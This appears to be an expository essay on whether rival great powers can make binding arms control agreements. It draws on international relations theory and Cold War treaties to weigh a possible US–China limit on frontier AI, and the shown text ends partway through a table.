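# Great-power rivalry and the feasibility of binding arms control agreements

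## What makes an agreement binding between rival great powers

Arms control is agreed restraint between rivals on the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The best known are the Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Researchers now ask whether the United States and China could accept comparable limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Like earlier treaties, such an agreement would create a legal duty that no court or police force could compel a great power to perform.

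No authority above states can enforce the agreements between them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, though they do not mean disorder. Anarchy matters most among the great powers, the states strong enough to contend militarily with the strongest state in the world, because nobody else can make them do much. The number of great powers is the system's polarity. A system is unipolar with one great power, bipolar with two, as during the Cold War, and multipolar with several.

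### Legal force and actual restraint

Treaties in force formally bind their parties under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 26 requires parties to perform them in good faith, and Article 27 bars a government from citing domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

Enforcement is much weaker. The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, can decide a dispute only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and left it in 1985, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). If a state ignores a judgment against it, Article 94 of the United Nations Charter lets the other side turn to the Security Council, which may act if it thinks action necessary. But the United States, Russia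 and China are among the Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto that action.

Nicaragua turned to the Security Council after winning a case against the United States over military and paramilitary activities on its territory. Security Council Report's *S/18428* records that the draft resolution called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment. United Nations records show that on 28 October 1986 eleven members voted for it, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it with the only vote against.

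That leaves enforcement to the parties themselves. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, identify three consequences for a state that breaks a commitment. Its reputation suffers, so other governments hesitate to make deals with it. The injured party may retaliate, usually at some harm to itself, or may stop complying too. Guzman and Meyer hold that these consequences are more severe when the commitment is legal. According to the Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, this is partly because governments judge the breach of a treaty more harshly than the breach of a political promise, and because a treaty shapes bureaucratic routines and strengthens its supporters at home. These pressures are real, but it is much less clear whether they can outweigh a large military advantage.

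"Binding" can therefore mean quite different things, and three terms help to keep them apart.

A legally binding agreement creates obligations under international law. International lawyers generally agree that an agreement is legally binding only if the parties intend it to be, a rule stated in Schachter's *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977). An example of a binding agreement is New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia undertook to cut their strategic nuclear forces to 1,550 warheads each.

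A political commitment is a promise that governments deliberately keep outside the law. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) reports a definition provisionally adopted by a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. It covers written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The committee avoided the word "parties", which belongs to treaties, and wrote of participants instead. A promise without legal force can still come with serious checking. The US government treated the 1986 Stockholm Document, on military activities in Europe, as only "politically binding", yet the document provided for inspections on the ground and from the air.

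A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces, came to work roughly this way. President Carter signed it in 1979 but stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced it would not ratify the treaty either. President Reagan nonetheless said the United States would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer recount that both governments then applied the treaty's rules voluntarily and reciprocally for several years.

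An agreement can be both legally binding and self-enforcing, and between great powers it probably has to be both to last. Legal force alone leaves gaps even when everyone respects the law. A signature is usually only the first step. A US president, for example, can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. Most arms treaties also allow withdrawal, so a government can end its restraint without breaking any law. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the clauses for ending earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. The START treaty of 1991 let either side withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and New START shortened the notice to three months.

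### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard explanation of why two states that both want peace would still need an agreement. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This happens often between states because the forces that protect one country can usually threaten another. It is rare inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. When a state arms, its rival arms in response, the first state sees its fears confirmed, and both may end up poorer and no safer.

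Jervis's main example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid the German coast, stop German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British saw it as an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring the British nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this view half correct. Germany did aim its navy at Britain, but the British tended to forget the threat their own ships already posed to Germany.

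A 1903 British army memorandum on building a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, lays out the same reasoning almost as a game theorist would. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The author concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentions a fourth possibility, that neither side builds, which is the outcome an arms control agreement would try to secure.

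How hard that outcome is to reach depends on what the rivals want most. Jervis uses two games to show the difference. In the Stag Hunt, named after a story in Rousseau, hunters who work together catch a stag, but any one of them can desert to chase a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing. Everyone likes cooperation best. Translated into arms, each state ranks the outcomes like this:

1. both disarm;
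2. it arms while the other does not;
3. both arm;
4. it disarms while the other arms.

In a Stag Hunt, both rivals most prefer mutual restraint, but cooperation can still fail because each may fear that the other will arm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to arm while its rival holds back, and mutual restraint is its second choice. If the two play only once, arming is the rational choice for both.

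Agreements become harder to rely on over time. Jervis notes that leaders who sincerely want to keep the peace cannot commit their successors to the same course, so a rival has to plan for whoever comes next.

The dilemma is worse when the available weapons favour attack, as *The Purposes of Arms Control* sets out in its review of theories of war. It is also worse when a state could not survive being cheated. Such a state must act on the first ambiguous sign because it lacks the margin of safety that would let it wait to see what its rival does. People can disagree about how wide that margin is. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb thought that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe.

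One party may leave or break an agreement and gain a decisive lead before the other can respond, a danger arms controllers call breakout. The usual protection is monitoring, which shortens the time a violation can stay hidden. Unilateral monitoring relies on a state's own means, such as satellites and espionage. Cooperative monitoring, such as inspections, data exchanges and sensors at the rival's sites, needs the rival's consent, and inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

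### The main agreements, 1922 to 2010

Rivals can sign an arms control agreement for different purposes. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that most reward a first strike) and advantage over the other side. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 served at least the last two. Its limits on battleships and fortified bases made it harder to attack across the Pacific, and the United States and Britain held Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of their own.

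Definitions of arms control also vary in breadth. Vaynman follows Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition, which covers all military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. This includes the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The agreements below are narrower because each restricted weapons themselves. Details of the two naval treaties come from the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* and EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, and the rest from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). The year given for each agreement is when negotiators finished the text or opened it for signature.

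| Year | Agreement | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy |
| 1930 | London Naval Treaty | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
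| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies |
| 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons |
| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | US and Soviet launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles |
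| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | US and Soviet missile defences: two sites each, cut to one in 1974 |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | US and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons |
| 1979 | SALT II (never ratified) | US and Soviet missile launchers and heavy bombers: 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
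| 1990 | Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | Certain conventional arms between the Atlantic and the Urals |
| 1991 | START I | US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons |
| 1993 | START II (never in force) | US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, with a ban on land-based missiles carrying several warheads |
| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons and the plants that make them |
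| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (US Senate voted against it in 1999) | All nuclear explosions |
| 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | US and Russian strategic warheads: 1,700 to 2,200 each |
| 2010 | New START (now expired) | US and Russian strategic forces: 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each |

### What a binding frontier AI regime would mean

A binding agreement on AI would set legal limits on training or deploying the most capable models, with some way to monitor compliance and some consequence for violations. Finke works through one version, in which the NATO countries and China agree to cap the compute, or processing power from specialised chips, that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would slow progress but not stop it, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Governments could instead prohibit models with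 particular abilities, such as copying themselves without human help or carrying out cyberattacks above a certain level. Finke thinks such limits might match the danger more closely, but nobody yet has a reliable way to specify them.

Consequences for breaking an agreement are harder to supply. Finke describes two possibilities in the existing proposals. One is sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, as in ordinary treaties, but both the United States and China hold a veto there. The other is for the signatories to jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such keys exist, and so sees damage to reputation as the main reason for a great power to comply.

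Breakout would also be a worry here. Finke recommends four months' notice before a state may withdraw, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

### Where the views divide

People who accept this account of anarchy and the security dilemma still disagree about how much rivals can achieve under it. They disagree partly about polarity. The political scientist John Mearsheimer expects great-power rivals to build only "thin" orders, whose institutions do little to restrain them, while others think rivals have strong selfish reasons to accept real limits. They also disagree about timing, since agreements may come only once a rivalry has cooled and the need for them has passed. Monitoring raises the more technical question of whether a state can show that it is complying without revealing secrets its rival could exploit.

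The Cold War treaties offer the most evidence on these questions. Some people think they held back weapons that the superpowers would otherwise have built, while others think governments were writing down what they already planned to do. Even if the treaties did restrain the superpowers, it is uncertain how much we can infer from them about AI. Private companies develop AI, it has large civilian uses, and satellites cannot count it as they can missile silos.

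## The view that rivalry permits only thin agreements

Mearsheimer has made the most detailed case that rivals can agree on little. He is a realist in international relations, meaning he expects states under anarchy to put security first and to judge treaties by their effect on the balance of power. His 2019 article *Bound to Fail* mainly explains why the institutions that the United States led after the Cold War broke down, but it also offers a general theory of which institutions exist under one, two or several great powers. That theory implies a less bleak prediction about arms control than his reputation suggests.

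### Orders as tools of the great powers

Mearsheimer builds his analysis on orders, which are organised groups of institutions that help govern how member states deal with one another. Institutions are rules that the great powers devise and agree to follow because they think obeying them serves their interests. When a rule conflicts with a vital interest, a great power ignores or rewrites it. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush was prepared to order even if it violated international law.

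Great powers still need international orders, partly because so much trade, pollution and disease crosses borders that governments want rules for handling it. Great powers also use institutions to control weaker states. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, finished negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and barred other members from getting any.

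In this vocabulary, an international order includes every great power and mainly serves to make cooperation among them easier. A bounded order leaves out at least one great power and usually exists to compete with it. Its members may cooperate very closely, and the leading state may coerce them into doing so, because a disciplined bloc competes better.

The number of great powers largely determines what kind of international order is possible. If there is only one great power, its ideology matters too.

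| Great powers | Ideology of the leading state | International order | Bounded orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Makes little difference | Realist | Yes, led by the main rivals |
| One | Universal, such as liberalism or communism | Ideological | No |
| One | Not universal | Agnostic | No |

When there are two or more great powers, the order is realist even if all of them are liberal democracies, because each still has to worry about the others' strength. A single great power has no equal to fear, so it can pursue other goals. If it holds an ideology that it thinks is right for everybody, it will try to spread that ideology, as Mearsheimer thinks the United States did after the Cold War. If it holds no such ideology, it will be more tolerant of how other countries govern themselves, and the order will be agnostic.

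Orders also differ in how much they affect their members. A thick order has institutions that substantially change what states do in both economic and military affairs. A thin order has weak institutions, or strong ones in only one of those areas.

### Why rivals build a thin order

Mearsheimer's argument about rivals combines these distinctions with the logic of anarchy:

1. Nobody can protect one great power from another, so each tries to gain power relative to its rivals, or at least not to lose any.
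2. Each therefore judges a proposed agreement by what it does to the balance of power, and no great power will sign one that diminishes its own power.
3. Institutions that include the rivals can cover only the matters on which their interests happen to coincide.
4. Each leading rival also wants the wealth and armed forces of its allies behind it, and builds strong institutions to organise them.

The result is a thin international order with a thick bounded order on each side. During the Cold War, the United States led NATO and the main Western economic institutions, while the Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, its trading bloc. The two sides traded little with each other, so they had little use for common economic rules, and the Soviet Union never joined the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. Both sat on the United Nations Security Council, but it had little influence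 on either.

This view allows for some arms control. Mearsheimer accepts that bitter rivals can share an interest in saving money, keeping destabilising weapons out of both arsenals and stopping other countries from going nuclear. He counts the Cold War agreements on these matters as part of the thin international order. In *Bound to Fail* he forecasts another thin international order, mainly for overseeing arms control agreements and keeping the world economy working, alongside two thick bounded orders, one led by the United States and one by China.

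In Mearsheimer's definition, "thin" describes a whole order rather than a single agreement. A strict treaty with inspectors on both sides' missile bases could therefore belong to a thin order if the rivals shared few other effective institutions. His theory allows a legally binding limit on a particular weapon, though it rules out a world in which common rules shape most of what the great powers do.

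The meaning of his claim that no great power signs away power depends on what a treaty's outcome is compared with, although the claim looks like a stricter test. Suppose one rival has 1,000 missiles and the other has 800. If each scraps 200, the stronger side's lead grows from 25 per cent to 33 per cent. If both instead accept a ceiling of 700, the lead disappears. If the comparison is with present arsenals, almost any treaty makes one side relatively weaker, so the claim implies that great powers will sign hardly any.

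Governments can instead compare a treaty with what would happen without it. If the weaker side is building quickly and would soon have 1,200 missiles, an equal ceiling helps the side that is now ahead. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 was a similar case. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 launchers for land-based long-range missiles and the United States 1,054, but the United States had no plans to build more, while the Soviet Union was adding them every year.

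On this second reading, Mearsheimer's claim is plausible but hard to refute, because a defender can describe almost any treaty that a great power has signed as better for its power than the alternative. The claim is more useful as a guide to negotiators. It implies that a proposal will probably fail if it would leave either rival weaker than it expects to be without a deal, however much the two would save.

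### What the 2026 article adds

Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, extends the argument to 226 years of great-power competition and forecasts the next fifty. According to the *India's World* summary of the article, he divides the record into an old multipolarity from 1800 to 1945, bipolarity from 1945 to 1991, a unipolar moment from 1992 to 2016, and a new multipolarity since 2017. The first period had nine great-power wars. In the second, the two superpowers competed intensely but never fought each other directly.

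Mearsheimer expects the world to remain multipolar until 2076, with the United States, China and Russia as the only great powers and India as the one possible addition. He does not expect China to overtake the United States. He thinks at least one major US–China crisis in that time is "likely, maybe even highly likely", and he sees a risk of nuclear escalation.

This makes the outlook darker but does not replace the 2019 typology. Mearsheimer writes that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete", and he now expects fifty years of competition in the kind of system that has produced the most wars. In a January 2026 interview, *The U.S. Must Prioritize Great Power Competition*, he said that the institutions to which all three powers belong would not disappear but would inevitably become less effective as the American and Chinese bounded orders grew stronger. In The Singju Post's (2026)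 transcript of the same interview, he names the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the institutions that survive, and adds that it is already difficult to get much cooperation among the great powers inside them.

Mearsheimer's examples of a Chinese bounded order are less convincing than his Cold War ones. He lists the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects), the BRICS group, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. All exclude the United States, as his definition requires. But Britain, Germany and Australia are members of the bank, and India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai group while also working with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad. The Warsaw Pact had no members with such ties to the United States. If the rival blocs are looser than they were in the Cold War, step four of the argument describes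 a process that is still incomplete.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. Jervis, by contrast, thought that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The disagreement matters for arms control because agreements often try to create those conditions, for example by banning weapons suited to a first strike. If Rosato is right, such bans will do little to change how rivals see each other, although the rivals might still find a particular ban worth having.

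### Two powers or several

In Mearsheimer's theory, the international order is realist and thin whether there are two great powers or five. Kenneth Waltz, who did the most to found Mearsheimer's structural school of realism, thought the difference between two and several was very important. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that two great powers can manage their relations more easily than a larger number can.

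Part of the reason is that the number of relationships grows faster than the number of states. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship to manage, three have three, and five have ten. The effort of bargaining therefore rises faster than the number of bargainers. Enforcement also gets harder. If one of two powers cheats, the other knows who did it and knows that nobody else will respond. Among five, each victim can hope that someone else will take on the burden of punishing the cheat.

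Waltz's other reason is that great powers depend more on their allies in a multipolar system. They may need those allies to survive, so they have to consult them and may follow them into a quarrel. The superpowers were so much stronger than everyone else that they could often ignore what their allies wanted. France and China both refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and the United States and the Soviet Union went ahead without them. The SALT limits also excluded British and French nuclear forces, over Soviet objections, because those forces were too small to make a decisive difference.

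But having only two powers makes one problem worse. Waltz himself stressed that insecure states ask who will gain more from a deal, even if both would gain something. Duncan Snidal examined this problem with formal models in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). When there are many states, a country that gains a little less than one partner can make up for it through deals with others, but when there are only two, it has no one else to deal with. Snidal concluded that worries about relative gains seriously obstruct cooperation mainly when two rivals face only each other and care a great deal about the gap between them.

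So two powers should find it easier to negotiate and police an agreement, but harder to find terms that neither thinks will favour the other. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the weapon. Waltz's advantages outweigh Snidal's problem when both sides already have enough weapons to destroy each other, because a small difference in numbers then changes little. The reverse is true if a small lead might prove decisive.

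There are too few historical cases to settle how much arms control depends on bipolarity. The bipolar Cold War produced many more agreements on major weapons than earlier periods did, but it was also the first nuclear rivalry, and satellites made it much easier to count the other side's forces. In the multipolar system of 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. The limits held for over a decade, until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. That is longer than several Cold War agreements lasted, so having more than two great powers does not make such agreements impossible.

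After the Soviet Union collapsed, Waltz (2000) continued to defend realism in *Structural Realism After the Cold War* against scholars who considered it obsolete. He argued that a theory becomes obsolete only if the conditions it assumes change, and that the international system was still anarchic. He took NATO's survival and growth after it lost its enemy as evidence that strong states maintain institutions for their own purposes. He also expected other countries to balance against American power eventually, though he admitted that the theory could not predict when.

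### Whether rules need a dominant state

A rival school holds that international rules work best when one state is much stronger than the rest. This view began with *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump after 1929 was so deep and long because the world economy lacked the stabiliser it needs, a single country that keeps its markets open in bad times, lends steadily abroad and supplies cash in a panic. Britain could no longer play this role in 1929, and the United States was unwilling to. Later scholars generalised this into hegemonic stability theory, a hegemon being a state that dominates the others.

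Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) applied similar reasoning to security. The dominant state sets rules that suit it and spends resources to uphold them. Other states grow at different rates, so power shifts while the rules stay the same, until a rising state concludes that it would gain more by overturning them than by accepting them. Gilpin argued that a great war has usually decided which state sets the next rules. On this account, a declining United States and a rising China would struggle to agree on binding rules because they disagree about whose strength the rules should reflect.

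The theory fits trade and money better than arms control. An open world economy benefits many countries that do nothing to maintain it, so a dominant state may have to maintain it alone. The benefits and burdens of limiting two rivals' missiles fall mainly on those two rivals. No dominant state backed the ABM Treaty or the INF Treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its large membership, is closer to Kindleberger's pattern, except that two superpowers jointly acted as the hegemon.

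Robert Keohane accepted that a dominant state makes institutions easier to create but thought they could continue without one. His *After Hegemony* (1984) examined why cooperation on trade, money and oil did not collapse as American dominance declined in the 1970s. He argued that institutions give governments information about what others are doing, make each new deal easier to reach and link today's bargain to later ones. They are hard to build, so even a disappointed member may prefer to keep an existing institution rather than start again. The underlying claim, that self-interested states can sustain cooperation because they will meet again, applies to rivals as well as friends, though its strength for rivals depends on how long they expect to keep dealing with each other.

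John Ikenberry went further and argued that institutions can restrain the dominant state. In *After Victory* (2001) he compared what the winners did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won has more power than it can expect to keep. By accepting some limits, it can get others to accept rules that will favour it once it is weaker. The weaker states go along because the rules make the leader less likely to dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry thinks democracies can do this best, since foreigners can watch them make decisions and can lobby them.

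*America Unrivaled* (2002), a book by Ikenberry, Waltz and colleagues, includes both positions, with an essay by Waltz in the part on how long unipolarity would last and a chapter by Ikenberry on democracy, institutions and American restraint. Mearsheimer's concept of bounded orders suggests a reply to Ikenberry. The postwar institutions that worked best, such as NATO, were bounded orders that tied the United States to its allies. Allies have reason to accept a leader's rules when they need its protection, but a rival great power lacks that reason. The Cold War evidence for Ikenberry's argument is therefore of little use for judging whether enemies can restrain each other.

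Other countries could also keep institutions going. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that alternatives to the major powers must play a larger role, whether the aim is to preserve the existing order, reform its institutions or replace them. This may well help with trade, health and climate. Middle powers could also host talks or staff an inspectorate for an arms agreement, but they do not own the weapons and so cannot limit them on the major powers' behalf.

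### The unipolar years as a test

From the early 1990s, no other state was as powerful as the United States. If binding rules need a dominant state, or if such a state has good reasons to bind itself, 1991 to 2010 should have been a good time for arms control.

Unipolarity gives reasons to expect either result. A state with no equal has a wide margin of safety, so it can tolerate the risk that another country will cheat. But it also has less to gain from restraining others, since they threaten it less, and more to lose from restraints on itself.

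The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence for the optimistic view. It gives inspectors access to declared sites and lets any member request a short-notice inspection elsewhere. The US Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, days before the convention took effect, and China and Russia ratified it the same year. The United States and Russia later destroyed the world's largest declared stockpiles.

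Even so, the convention did not require the United States to give up much that it wanted. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush had promised to destroy the rest. The United States, a dominant state, did accept a binding rule, but Congress limited how far the rule applied on American territory. The president may refuse an inspection that would threaten national security, and inspectors may not take samples out of the country for analysis.

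START I took effect in December 1994 and required the United States and Russia to cut their strategic arsenals to 6,000 warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules. The two superpowers had negotiated it over nine years and signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, so its terms owe much to bipolarity. American dominance helped bring it into force. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil, and Washington used aid, pressure and security assurances to persuade them to give up the weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This matches Mearsheimer's description of how the strongest state uses institutions to restrain weaker ones.

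In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which President Clinton had been the first leader to sign. The treaty needed 67 votes, but only 48 senators supported it and 51 opposed it. It would arguably have preserved an American advantage, since the United States had already carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, far more than China. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and worried that American warheads would become unreliable. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. That December it gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. Russia responded the day after the withdrawal took effect by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II.

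The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 lies somewhere between these cases. It was legally binding, but it had no verification rules of its own, and its warhead limit applied only on the last day of 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. New START, signed in 2010, had inspections, data exchanges and limits that applied for years. The US Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26.

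Unipolarity alone therefore did not determine whether the United States would accept binding limits. The United States rejected one treaty and approved another under the same distribution of power, and the main changes between 2002 and 2010 were the president and the administration's view of arms control. Polarity better explains whom the rules constrained. The United States supported rules that restrained others or banned weapons it no longer wanted, and it resisted most when a rule would have blocked something it planned to do. The test ban counts against Ikenberry's argument that a dominant state will accept restraint now to secure good rules for later, because the United States would have given up little for a fairly clear and lasting advantage.

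Bipolarity also cannot explain the timing of agreements, because it was constant throughout the Cold War. The system had two great powers from 1945 to 1991, but they signed no limits on their strategic forces until 1972, and in 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of talks on the missiles that it agreed to abolish four years later. These changes have to be explained by technology, domestic politics and the state of relations between the two governments.

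Alignments can also contradict the theory. According to India's World, Mearsheimer calls the present partnership between Moscow and Beijing an important anomaly, because Russia and the United States would otherwise have strong reasons to balance China together. He blames NATO enlargement and the war in Ukraine. If policy can override structure on something as basic as alignment, it can presumably also lead rivals to sign or reject a treaty despite structural pressures.

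### How many great powers there are now

Scholars disagree about the polarity of the present system. Mearsheimer counts three great powers, with China close behind the United States in military power and Russia the weakest. *Strategic Assessment 2025*, published by the US National Defense University's press, names the same three.

Lind counts only two great powers, the United States and China, in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) and again in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025). She thinks people often demand too much of a challenger, because past great powers did not need to match the leading state to compete with it dangerously. The Soviet Union, for instance, kept up an intense competition despite a much weaker economy. Her method draws thresholds from data on national power between 1820 and 1990 (India's World, *The global order is now bipolar, dominated by the U.S. and China*). By these standards,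 China qualifies as a superpower on most dimensions, while Russia and India fall short even of great-power status.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the world has only one pole, the United States, and is not about to become bipolar or multipolar. They accept that China has narrowed the gap, and describe the present system as partial unipolarity, compared with the total unipolarity of the 1990s. In their view, China remains a regional military power, whereas the United States can project force around the world and has a large lead in advanced technology.

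Much of this dispute is about definitions. Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States but an economy several times smaller than China's, so its status depends on how much weight one gives to each. All of these writers recognise that China is the strongest challenger and that the United States is still ahead on balance.

Mearsheimer predicts a thin, realist international order whether there are two great powers or three, with some arms control where interests coincide. If there were only one, his theory would allow an ideological or agnostic order without rival blocs. But the United States and China are plainly competing over security, and the record from 1991 to 2010 gives little reason to think that a dominant United States would be more willing to bind itself. Partial unipolarity would also give China a reason to refuse limits that would keep it in second place.

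The choice matters much more on Waltz's reasoning, especially for nuclear weapons. Two rivals can settle on equal numbers, but three cannot all feel safe if each fears the other two will combine against it. If each insists on at least as many weapons as the other two together, adding up the three demands requires the total to be at least twice itself, which is possible only if all three have none. Some compromise is still possible if two of the powers trust each other, or if the smallest arsenal is small enough to ignore, as Britain's and France's were. Neither condition is secure today. When the first Trump administration pressed China to join nuclear talks in 2019 and 2020, Beijing refused, saying its arsenal was far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

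An agreement on another technology might not have this problem. The number of parties it needs depends on who can build the technology, and the countries whose armies and warheads make them great powers do not always lead in AI. Two states could have Waltz's easier two-party negotiation over AI while still facing a three-way one over nuclear weapons. But they would also face Snidal's difficulty at its worst, because there would be no third party to offset one side's gains over the other.

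## The view that rivals can bind themselves out of self-interest

Around 1960 a group of American strategists started from the fact that both sides can lose a nuclear war, which worries about relative power tend to obscure. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, set out the implications in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a short book that drew on a summer study at Harvard and MIT. According to Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, copies circulated widely among members of the incoming Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration.

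### What enemies have in common

Schelling and Halperin based their definition of arms control on the interests they thought enemies share in making war less likely, less violent and less costly to prepare for. Even hard-line anti-communists accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the surprising claim was that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate over weapons, where most people thought their interests were most opposed. Schelling denied that a Soviet gain had to be an American loss, since both countries could lose together.

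An unwanted war could begin through what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose that being struck first would do a country 100 units of damage, while striking first would reduce the damage to 60. Even a leader who wants peace would do better to attack if the chance that the other side is about to strike is above 60 per cent. Each side's preparations make the other more afraid, so their estimates of that chance can climb quickly in a crisis. Suppose instead that both countries put their missiles where an attacker cannot destroy them, so that striking first reduces the damage by only 5 units. A leader would then do better to attack only if the chance of an enemy strike was above 95 per cent.

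On this reasoning, a good agreement need not reduce the number of weapons. Schelling (1960) wanted to make each side's ability to retaliate more secure, less prone to accidents and less dependent on firing quickly. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), he describes arms control as an extension of traditional strategy and doubts that it always lowers the level of armament. Some American analysts even thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

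Rivals can still have an interest in limiting damage after they go to war. Jervis points out that the enemies in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas throughout the war and from bombing cities at first, although some of them may have misjudged what was to their advantage.

But a country that fears war can also benefit from its enemy's fear of it. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling wrote a memorandum, which President Kennedy read, on how the United States might use nuclear weapons. He recommended choosing targets to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of a wider war, and treated the destruction of the target as incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that each side would respond with more weapons until somebody decided to launch a full first strike. Gavin sees a real conflict between this advice and *Strategy and Arms Control*, because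 arms control removes dangers that the advice exploits. The United States shared the Soviet interest in avoiding war, but it had also promised to defend West Berlin, which it could not hold with conventional forces, so it had a reason to keep some of the danger alive.

### When restraint is safe

Schelling and Halperin showed that rivals can gain from restraint. Whether they can accept the risks of restraint depends largely on how severe the security dilemma is. Jervis traced that severity to two conditions in his 1978 article.

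Whether an arms race dies down depends partly on whether attack or defence is cheaper. Suppose that fifty cents spent on defence cancels out a dollar spent on attack. If one country adds $100 million to its forces, its rival can restore its own safety with $50 million. The first country then needs only $25 million to respond, and the race soon ends. If attack is cheaper, each response has to be larger than the last. Jervis separates this question of cost from whether, with the weapons already in place, it is better to strike first or to wait, which affects how dangerous a crisis is.

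The other condition is whether a country can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. If it can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by the weapons it buys. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds and described what each would look like with nuclear weapons.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
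|---|---|---|
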